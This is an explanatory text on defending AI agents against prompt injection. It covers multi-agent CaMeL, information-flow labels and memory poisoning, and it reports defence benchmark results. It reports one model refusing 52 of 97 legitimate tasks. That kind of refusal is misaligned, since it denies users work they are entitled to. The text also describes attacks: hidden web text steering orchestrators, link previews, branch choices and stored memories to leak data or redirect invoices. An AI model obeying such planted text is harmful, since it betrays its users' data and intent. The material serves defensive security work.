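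Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that have to change the plan of the agent that first reads the hostile text. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, a public record made a database agent query a private table. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials because the record couldn't add a query to a program that was already finished.

They also proved that the weakness is general. Let *π*(*q*) be the program that an agent's planner model writes for an instruction *q*, and let *d* be the output of an untrusted tool. An agent working alone is safe because *q* comes from the user and doesn't depend on *d*. If a system has at least two agents and one of them can call the untrusted tool, that agent must have another agent above or below it.

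- If there is an agent below it, some user request will make the first agent call the tool and then write an instruction *q*(*d*) that contains the output. The second agent's program is *π*(*q*(*d*)), so *d* can change it.
- If there is an agent above it, the upper agent can call it once, receive *d*, and call it again with an instruction containing *d*. Its second program then depends on *d*.

The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool's result and have one tool's result passed to another, which is true of most useful assistants. It shows that each such system has at least one request that will expose it, but not that every request will.

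Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two channels. The first carries a message in ordinary language for the receiving agent's planner model to read. The second carries named values that the planner model can use in its program but can't read. The orchestrator would write "send the provided content to the recipient" in the first channel and put Julie's name and the summary in the second.

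The interpreter enforces this format, because asking the orchestrator to follow it would not be enough. It rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each value's label attached as the value moves to the next agent. Rejecting those messages fixes the plan of the whole system, because every agent now plans from text derived only from the user's request and other trusted information. Keeping the labels attached allows policies to apply across agents. The present software may not always reject the messages it should, because the interpreter can miss a dependency that arises through a condition, such as when an untrusted value determines which assignment the program skips. Peters-Gill and colleagues also considered only systems in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent.

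In the venue assistant, ordinary code sends the email, so there is no second planner model that the website's content could reach. If the designer replaced that code with a mail agent, the system would have to pass the comparison to the agent through the data channel.

### Security gained and tasks lost with several agents

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents in each setting and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each of three arrangements: no protection, CaMeL in every agent, and multi-CaMeL. They used no policies, so the results measure only the protection of the plan.

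| Model | Attack success rate: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Utility without attacks: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

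The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without protection to 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent, and to 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745, all of which used boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator copied an injected page into its instruction to the Slack agent, which sent a malicious link to someone else.

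GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, account for nearly all of the improvement. Without protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark, so multi-CaMeL lowered its utility by 20.6 percentage points with no measured gain. Such a model would benefit only against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which determined attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

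The strongest models generally lost less utility than the others. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points each. Claude Fable 5 lost 16.5 points, but it refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks with no attack present, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its utility fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Results varied more on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks designed for several agents. Over 112 tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's utility from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. Nearly all of the loss came from running CaMeL in each agent. Separating the two channels lowered their utility by less than one further percentage point on average, so a designer who has already accepted CaMeL has little reason not to separate the channels between strong agents too.

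Most of the lost tasks failed because an agent had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that another step was necessary, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. An ordinary orchestrator might have detected the substitution when it read the answer, but the CaMeL orchestrator's planner model never received the answer, so its program continued with the wrong data.

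## Labelling data and carrying the labels through the model

Information-flow control lets an assistant keep choosing steps as it reads data, which it couldn't do if it wrote its whole program before reading anything. Software outside the model labels every piece of data at its source, works out the label of anything made from that data, and checks the labels before each action. The rules come from Bell-LaPadula and Biba, and CaMeL's interpreter tags the values in its programs in a similar way. The hard part is deciding how to label text that a model has written.

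### Assign, combine, check

The simplest useful label records whether data is public or private and whether it is trusted or untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) arranges the four combinations in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that carries the restrictions of both. The join operation, written ⊔, finds this label.

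Suppose the user has checked the venue contract, so the software labels it trusted and private. The venue's website is untrusted and public. A comparison of the two gets the label

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

1. A call with consequences may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
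2. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient may read that data.

Emailing the comparison to Dana breaks both rules, because the text comes partly from a website and Dana is not on the list of people who may read the contract. The user still wants to send the email, so the system needs an endorsement for the website's text and a release for the contract's terms.

Labels can also list people, as CaMeL's do for readers. When two items are combined, the result's label keeps only the readers they share, but lists everyone who may have written either item. If the user, a business partner and an accountant may read the contract, and the user, the partner and Dana may read the event budget, only the user and the partner may read a summary of both.

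Designers also choose how much text one label covers. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest marking an email's subject and body as untrusted but its sender's address as trusted, because the address has a strict format. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling web text by the site it came from. Finer labels leave more data usable, but developers have to get more of them right.

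### How labels spread until nothing is permitted

A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the output has to carry the join of all the labels there. That join can only become more restrictive as the context grows.

If the venue assistant works in a single context, the labels change as follows.

1. The user's request arrives. The context is trusted and public.
2. The assistant opens the contract. The context becomes trusted and private.
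3. The model asks to search for the venue's website. The search would send text from a private context to an outside company, so the second policy blocks it.
4. Suppose the user releases the venue's name and the page arrives. The context is now untrusted and private, so the assistant may not send mail, change a calendar or search again.

The label stays for the rest of the conversation. If the user then asks for a reminder about a dentist's appointment, the software refuses that too, even though the reminder has nothing to do with the contract or the website. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

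Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulator to test how far better design can prevent label creep. They varied the number of agents, the mix of agents and the connections between them. Some arrangements lost less utility than others, but none could fully prevent the loss, because labels could still only become more restrictive. They conclude that systems also need ways to lower labels. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that label creep may make agents unusable unless researchers devise safe automatic rules for releasing data.

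### FIDES: hiding text and asking narrow questions

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the context's label low by excluding restrictive data from the context. When a tool returns a result, the software shows the planner model only the parts that would leave the context's label unchanged and stores the rest in variables. For an email, the planner model might see the date and the sender's address, with variable names in place of the subject and body. The model can choose the next step based on what it sees, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance.

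FIDES also labels a tool call separately from its arguments. A policy for messages can require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but accept an untrusted body. Text from the venue's website could then appear in Dana's email but could not determine the address. Accepting the untrusted body is an endorsement built into the policy, so only the release of the contract's terms still needs a decision.

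Hiding data doesn't help when the next step depends on it, such as when a user asks the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The software fetches the emails and stores their text in variables.
2. The planner model asks the reader model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only "yes" or "no". The software enforces this by preventing the reader model from generating anything else.
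3. The planner model looks at the answer. Untrusted data has now entered its context, but only one bit of it.
4. If the answer is "yes", the reader model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The label records the answer's format as well as its origin, so a policy can allow an action based on an untrusted "yes" but not one based on an untrusted paragraph. A hostile email could still cause a false "yes" and supply the details of an unwanted meeting, but it could not make the assistant send a file.

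Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the utility without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The second column of figures shows how much label creep reduces utility. Travel was unaffected because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. FIDES recovered part of the loss elsewhere, and on average its completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the advantage grew to 16 points. Much of FIDES's trouble in the travel setting came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables, and o1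 raised its utility there from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intentional, since several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but with checks none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables restore some of the utility lost by adding the checks.

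The zero is partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack in the test. The designer of a real assistant has no such list of attacks. The tested version also did not enforce the narrow answer formats, so these figures provide little evidence of how well that feature works.

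One banking task succeeded for a poor reason. The user had asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner model, which could see amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, because labels track where data came from, not whether a decision is sensible.

FIDES's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that moves directly into an action, but not what an outsider can infer from the assistant's choice of actions. If the assistant looks up lawyers only when a contract contains a penalty clause, anyone who sees the search can infer that the contract has one. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, since it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something private.

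*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES-style tracking with a new tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios built for the purpose. In 40 of them, data influenced the agent's choice of action, and the FIDES-style tracker missed this in 23. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 scenarios where the data had no effect. In the same two groups, NeuroTaint missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm, but it wrongly flagged all 14 harmless scenarios in a separate group where sources overlapped in topic.

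### Masking text, or asking the user

RTBAS, built by Zhong and colleagues, removes irrelevant text from the context before each step. A screener selects the parts of the conversation that the next step needs. The software then joins the labels of those parts and masks any text with a more restrictive label than the result. For the dentist reminder, it would mask the contract and the web page, making the context trusted and public again.

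A mistake by the screener mostly makes the assistant less useful. If the screener leaves out something important, the model has to work without that text. If it selects too much, the label rises and the user gets an unnecessary confirmation request. Zhong and colleagues tried a second language model as the screener, and also a small neural network that uses the model's internal attention scores to estimate which passages influenced an output.

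RTBAS blocked every one of AgentDojo's original 629 attacks that violated its policy. Under attack, its utility was less than 1% below an undefended agent's with the language-model screener and 3% below with the other screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4% respectively. In the Slack setting, utility fell to 22% and 33%, because many of those tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. The test refused every call that needed confirmation, so a user willing to approve some of them would have completed more tasks. The language-model screener raised the average time for a banking task from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

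*Sightline* (2026) makes labels less restrictive by leaving the text in the context and dropping the labels of inputs that it estimates did not affect the output. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and had misses in 3.9% of episodes. A miss matters more than in RTBAS, because the model has read the text whose label was dropped.

Prompt Flow Integrity, the two-agent design of Kim and colleagues, replaces untrusted results with identifiers much like FIDES's variables. The system asks the user, instead of refusing, when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged action. Its alert shows the data, its source and where it would go. On AgentDojo, the system raised 64% fewer alerts than an agent that asked before every tool call. With GPT-4o, it completed 61.86% of tasks while resisting the attacks on them, compared with 12.37% for an undefended agent. Across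 the four models tested, it failed some tasks that the undefended agent could complete, more than half of them because its agents misused the identifiers.

### What a noninterference theorem guarantees

Tracking protects only the flows it covers, and gaps are easy to overlook. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe two gaps in CaMeL in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a public variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never labels `rich` as private. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send an email that depends on `rich`.

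The second gap is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that CaMeL uses to retry failed programs. This loop does not track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could extract the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. Its programs can prompt a model, branch off or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. The interpreter labels every value and tracks the label of the decisions that led to each step. They proved the calculus's security theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the proofs cover the same interpreter that calls the model.

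Their main theorem is a form of noninterference, the principle that data an observer may not see must not affect anything the observer can see. Imagine two runs of the venue assistant that differ only in the private contract, with a cancellation fee of £500 in one and £5,000 in the other. An observer limited to public data should not be able to tell which contract the assistant read. A model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities:

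if *C₀* ∼ₘ *C₁* and *e₀* ∼ₘ *e₁*, then ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C₀*, *e₀*⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C₁*, *e₁*⟧ₘ

Here *m* is the most restrictive label the observer may see, *C* is the conversation so far, *e* is the program, and *pc* is the label of the decisions that led to this point. The sign ∼ₘ means "looks the same to the observer". The double brackets stand for the probability of each final result, grouping together results the observer cannot tell apart. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that the run never finishes.

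The sign ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities *μ* and *ν* are compatible if a third set *ω* is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to no more than 1:

*μ* ≤ *ω*, *ν* ≤ *ω* and Σ*ω* ≤ 1

If every run finishes, both sets add up to 1, so they are identical and the observer learns nothing. If some runs don't finish, the difference between the two sets (half the sum of the differences for each result) is at most the average chance of not finishing. For example, if the run fails to finish 10% of the time with the £500 contract and 30% with the £5,000 one, the difference is at most 0.2.

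The theorem holds for every label and every program in the language. For integrity, this means a hostile page cannot affect any value the system labels as trusted, unless the program endorses something.

The guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes. A blocked action also stops a run, so a refusal can reveal something about private data. The calculus does not represent time, so the theorem does not cover leaks through how long a run takes. The theorem also assumes that developers label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool, and it treats outside data sources as part of the program.

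By design, a program that endorses untrusted data gives up some of the integrity guarantee. A second theorem shows that the confidentiality guarantee still holds, so endorsement cannot release a secret, no matter how the program endorses data or what the attacker writes.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in the language to test whether such strict tracking leaves a usable assistant. An agent that reads a real error message before trying again would carry the message's label into its next plan. Randori therefore tests its program on artificial data until it works, then runs it once on the real data. The planner model may include endorsements in the program, but only if it writes them before it reads anything untrusted.

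Randori resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking setting, across three models. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of legitimate runs, while CaMeL completed 66.7% without policies and 37.5% with them. The security figure is somewhat weaker evidence for labelling than it appears, because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required tools or files that the task's program would never use, and a fixed plan generally stops those attacks without labels.

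Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked Randori to make a payment by following instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and Randori's program endorsed them. Removing endorsement blocked the attack, but it also blocked the task when the file had not been tampered with. This change reduced utility from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus.

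### Who may authorise a release or an endorsement

Text from the venue's website must not be able to authorise the email to Dana, or an attacker could include the authorisation in the attack. Robust declassification is the principle that private data should be released only by a decision made in a trusted context. In FIDES, the planner model could make that decision because it has seen the user's request but not the page. The planner could still misread the request, so the decision should only allow the contract's cancellation terms to be sent to Dana in this email.

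Users can also decide directly who receives their data. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, which asks the user whether a particular recipient may have a particular item and stores the answer. If a user lets an airline have their passport number, GAAP won't ask again at the next check-in, but it will ask before a friend receives the number.

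GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. When the airline later returns a booking confirmation, GAAP assumes it may contain anything the user has given that airline, so it asks the user about the passport number before the assistant forwards the confirmation to a friend. In tests by Stanley and colleagues, GAAP blocked all attacks that tried to disclose private data, and reduced task success by up to 10%. It trusts neither the model nor the user's prompt. It guarantees confidentiality but not integrity, so it could keep the contract from a stranger but would not stop the website from falsifying the comparison.

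Endorsement depends on whether the data can be trusted. Dana may be entitled to read the contract, but that doesn't make a payment instruction from the website trustworthy. Prompt Flow Integrity lets untrusted text guide the trusted agent only if that agent asked for instructions and the user approves the text. The user can choose to trust the source once, always or never. Always trusting a website is risky because its contents can change after the user approves it.

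Developers can authorise some exceptions in advance. For example, a mail assistant could endorse a category that the reader model picks from a fixed list of tags. In a company, the right to release a document may belong to its owner rather than the assistant's user, since an employee who is allowed to read a contract may not be allowed to send it to outsiders.

### What labels miss

Data can be mislabelled at the source. In one of RTBAS's test cases, the system did not track a possible injection because it was in text the user had written, which the software labelled as trusted. A tool can also remove a label by accident. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends its user a private message and then reads it back with a tool that labels all sent messages as public.

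Many companies attach sensitivity labels to their documents, but an assistant can act only on the labels it receives. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*, published on 2 December 2026, announces a setting that stops Claude from reading files and emails with Microsoft Purview labels chosen by the organisation. Anthropic describes it as "a best-effort filter that depends on the labels Microsoft reports". The setting is off by default and does not cover every file or every place where people use Claude, and Anthropic warns against using it to replace access controls. It controls only what Claude may read, which is simpler than carrying a label through to everything Claude writes.

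In branch steering, untrusted data determines which of a program's planned branches runs. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this attack on computer-use agents. It can succeed even when every label is correct. Suppose a program pays an invoice if the reader model answers "approved" and asks the user otherwise. A hostile document can trigger the payment even if the recipient and amount come from trusted records.

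A strict system such as the LLMbda calculus marks everything that happens inside a branch with the label of the value that selected the branch. The payment would then count as untrusted and the policy would block it, but the policy would also block many legitimate choices. COBRA, the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), instead applies constraints to individual branches. It kept 97% of the utility of a CaMeL-style agent with the same models, and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 legitimate test cases. In one of the four, constraints from several nested branches combined to forbid the action.

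Many assistants automatically fetch a link preview as soon as a web address appears in the conversation. This adds the page's title and description to the context without the user or the model requesting them. If label tracking doesn't cover the preview software, the text enters the context without an "untrusted" label.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put instructions in such hidden page descriptions. The agent sent private data from its context to an outside server and then gave the user a normal summary of the page. The attack worked in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model with the secret placed directly in its context. A frontier model would probably follow the instructions far less often, but the label would still be missing.

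A designer can close this gap by treating each preview as a tool call, so that the software checks the address for private data before fetching it and labels whatever comes back as untrusted. Lan and colleagues also found that limiting the agent to approved domains and inspecting redirects worked much better than warnings in the prompt. Inspecting outgoing requests one at a time was less reliable, because an attacker could have the agent split a secret across several requests.

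## Keeping long-term memory from carrying an attack forward

Removing a hostile page from the context ends its influence only if nothing from the page remains after the session. AgentSys discards each worker's context for this reason, but many assistants keep a long-term memory of facts, preferences and procedures for later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or instructions into that memory. A planner model that treats its memories as trusted text may then base a plan on the attacker's words, even if the web page they came from was never in its context.

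### How a web page becomes the user's preference

Suppose the designer of the venue assistant adds a model that summarises each session for the memory.

1. The user asks about cancellation terms. Hidden text on the venue's page states that the user likes a certain address to receive copies of all invoices.
2. When the session ends, the summarising model reads the whole record, including the page. It stores a note that the user wants invoices copied to that address, and leaves out where this came from.
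3. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to email an invoice to Dana. The memory search returns the note because it concerns invoices.
4. The assistant sends Dana the invoice and the attacker a copy. Its context holds only the request, the invoice and what looks like the user's own preference, so a check that trusts memory has no reason to object.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, named the failure in step 2. In their tests on scenarios based on AgentDojo, models presented outside text as the user's history, or as something similarly authoritative, in at least 95.8% of cases. Summarising can also remove the suspicious wording a filter would look for but keep the part that triggers the action.

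### Attacks on real assistants

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a website could plant a memory that made ChatGPT leak data in every later conversation. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but Futurism quotes Rehberger as saying that a website could still store memories.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Tenable demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT, which used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a comment on a blog or news site could still make ChatGPT store an instruction to leak those memories, presumably because ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answer. The flaw was unpatched when Tenable published it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed some of the seven weaknesses Tenable found.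 The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI also patched ZombieAgent, another attack that used ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services.

Companies have tried memory poisoning as marketing. Microsoft (2026) found many links on public websites that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt is an instruction to remember a particular company as a good one to recommend.

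In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages of such an attack (storing a false memory, retrieving it and acting on it) on six models from early 2026. When a later request concerned a related topic, the memory software retrieved 90% to 98% of the false memories. In tasks that involved tools, the models then acted on 60% to 89% of the memories they received. The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of these related tasks, depending on the model. It rarely worked when the later request was unrelated.

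Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. The products' own protections therefore did not stop most of these attacks, but these are not general success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

An attack that fails at first can succeed later through the assistant's long-term memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one hostile passage to a tool result and then gave the assistant ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions. In one test, an assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna with the memory system Mem0 obeyed the passage immediately in 9.7% of runs, but did what the attacker wanted in 21.0% of later tasks. When the memory already contained about 48 ordinary conversations, the attack affected fewer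 later tasks, between 0% and 5.3% across five memory systems. With the worst system, it still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

### Who may write to memory

Either the model that talks to the user decides what to store, or a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides. Both are usually language models, so both can mistake a page's text for the user's wishes. The table shows how often Pulipaka and colleagues got a false preference or belief stored. In the last column, the model writes its own memories but is instructed not to store anything from outside content, which is enclosed in markers. The attack there was adapted to this defence.

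| Model | Model writes memories | Separate manager | Model writes, with warnings and markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 56.4% |

Warnings and markers are easy to add and worth having, but the results for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 show why a designer shouldn't depend on them. Another prompt-based defence reduced the rate for Kimi to 6.2%, but an adapted attack raised it back up to 64.6%. That defence still let the models save memories when users asked.

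Under a firmer rule, a model that has read untrusted content can only propose memories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) keeps these proposals apart from trusted memories, and software outside the model controls which ones become trusted. Trusted memories must also fit a fixed structure and carry little authority. For example, the venue assistant could store a cancellation fee as a number, but not a free-text instruction about invoices. But many useful memories, such as how the user likes a difficult client to be addressed, don't fit a fixed structure.

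Software could let the user approve anything else, preferably by showing the exact note and its source. It shouldn't treat a message in the user's turn as approval, because a link may have supplied the text. The memory store also has to check where a write request comes from. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas susceptible to Tainted Memories exploit* describes a flaw in OpenAI's browser that let a malicious site write to memory by forging a web request, an ordinary browser attack.

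Strict rules about what an assistant can save to long-term memory also keep out information it could have used later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving memories readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### What each entry must record

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), a defence by Xu and colleagues, stores each memory's content along with its source, how far to trust that source, the changes made to the memory, the risks of using it, and whether it derives from outside content. The summarising model writes only the content. The surrounding software fills in the other fields from its own records, so a page's content can't gain authority by including a claim that the user has confirmed something.

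A memory may combine several sources, and PPMF limits each claim's authority to that of its least trusted source. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, outside content, trusted tools, the user's history, the user's explicit confirmation, and the system itself. Only a recorded confirmation for the same user, action and target can raise a claim's level. The invoice note would therefore stay at the level of outside content no matter how often a model rewrote it.

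Writing the source into the note's text is not enough to stop an attack. When Xu and colleagues tried this with a small model and no other check, 96.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86.7% for ordinary notes. A digital signature isn't enough either, because it proves only who wrote the entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, point out that the assistant itself writes and correctly signs the poisoned summary. Their system also records which earlier entries were in the context when the assistant wrote each new one.

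### One memory or several

If every task shares one memory, a hostile page read while planning a party can affect the user's work months later. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on a mix of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In four of them, an attack aimed at one kind of task also took effect during another kind, although less often.

Giving each project its own memory would block that route, provided no shared summary connects them. It would not protect later tasks in the same project, where the attack works best. The assistant would also lose useful connections. If the user mentioned Dana's nut allergy in a work conversation, the assistant wouldn't know about it when choosing the party menu. Yang and colleagues did not test separate memories, so they measured neither the benefit nor the loss.

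Splitting memory by person and by sensitivity mainly protects confidentiality. In a shared household assistant, one person's memories should not appear in another's conversation. Health details and home addresses could go in a separate store that the assistant never opens during web tasks. This would have limited the attack in which Claude leaked remembered details about a user through its choice of links. A small common store of facts that the user has confirmed and doesn't mind sharing could restore some of the convenience lost by splitting memory.

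### Applying labels when a memory returns

As with documents, the software should check permissions before the search ranks its results. Each memory returned needs to keep its label when it enters the context, where the usual rules for combining labels apply. If the invoice note enters without its label, the software will treat it as trusted.

PPMF also checks which memories support a proposed action. It matches the action's details, such as an email address or account number, to the entries that contain them, and judges the action by the least trusted match. Outside content is enough for looking something up. Opening a page or moving around a site needs support from the user's history, and sending something, making a purchase or changing a password needs the user's confirmation. The assistant could still use the venue's opening hours from memory, but it couldn't send an invoice to an address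 that only the venue's page had supplied.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 726 scenarios based on AgentDojo, with 20 irrelevant memories added to each. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. A content filter reduced the attack success rate to 51.8% and allowed 77.3% of legitimate actions. PPMF stopped every attack. PPMF allowed 99.0% of legitimate actions when the search returned 20 memories but only 79.4% when it returned 10, because the search sometimes missed the record of the user's confirmation. All the legitimate actions had such a record, so the test doesn't show how often real users would have to confirm something.

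The result also depends on accurate records. When 20% of the provenance fields were missing, PPMF still blocked every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

MemLineage follows the links between entries instead. In one test, an assistant summarised an outside document, and a later session retrieved only the summary. With GPT-5.3-Codex and no defence, the assistant sent the email the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials (25%). With MemLineage it never did, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. Withholding all memories would also prevent the attack, but it would make the memory useless.

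A designer using MemLineage has to decide when one entry counts as derived from another. Treating an entry as derived from everything that was in the context is safest, but it leads to label creep. MemLineage can instead score each link from 0 to 1 and ignore weak ones. If the scores along a chain of summaries are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, a threshold of 0.3 loses the untrusted label at the fifth step. An entry with no strong links then counts as trusted by default, so an attacker benefits from anything that lowers the scores. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues for permanently tying an entry's authority to its original source, so that rewriting the entry can't change that authority.

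### When entries expire

Poisoned memories tend to lose influence over time, but designers can't count on it. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems, and attacks became less frequent over later sessions in four of them. In the fifth, Letta, they still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the hostile text arrived. Letta includes a block of core memory in every session, so a poisoned entry there doesn't need to be retrieved by a search.

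An expiry date on a memory entry limits how long an attacker can benefit from it, but users have to repeat information that has expired. It makes sense for notes from web pages to expire quickly and for confirmed preferences to last until the user changes them. A derived entry should expire no later than the untrusted sources behind it. Otherwise, copies of a poisoned note could remain after the note itself expires. Such copies appeared in all five of Yang and colleagues' systems. Expiry is the weakest of these protections because it does nothing during the first sessions, when most of the attacks succeeded.

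### Removing a poisoned page and everything derived from it

Deleting a memory often leaves its content elsewhere. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's list of saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, but Copilot later mentioned the fact again because the chat history still contained it. Google's Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies to them can contain the same information.

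Ohrimenko's remedy is a provenance graph, with a link from each item to everything a model wrote while that item was in its context. The items to remove are the bad source *m* and everything reachable from it:

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m₁*) ∪ Dep(*m₂*) ∪ …

where *m₁*, *m₂* and so on are the items written with *m* in the context. Suppose the user discovers that the venue's page was hostile after the assistant has stored five notes.

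| Note | Made from | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy invoices to a certain address | The venue's page | Delete |
| 2. Comparison of cancellation terms | The page and the contract | Replace with the contract's terms |
| 3. Summary of the party plans | Notes 1 and 2, and the user's message about the budget | Rebuild from the new note 2 and the message |
| 4. Procedure for sending party invoices | Note 3 | Rebuild from the new note 3, or delete |
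| 5. The dentist's address | Another message from the user | Keep |

Here Dep(page) contains the page and notes 1 to 4. A search for the attacker's address would probably find notes 1, 3 and 4 but miss note 2, which may contain false cancellation terms.

Note 3 is the difficult one because it merges good and bad sources. The hostile instruction may have changed how the model phrased the budget, and nobody can reliably remove only what came from the page. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts each entry's sources to distinguish entries that depend only on the deleted item from those that also have other sources. Here, that would mean deleting note 1 and rebuilding note 3. Rebuilding requires the original budget message, so an assistant that discards conversations after summarising them can't recover this way. Anything written with note 3 in the context is also suspect, even a later note about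 catering. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits this spread by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages.

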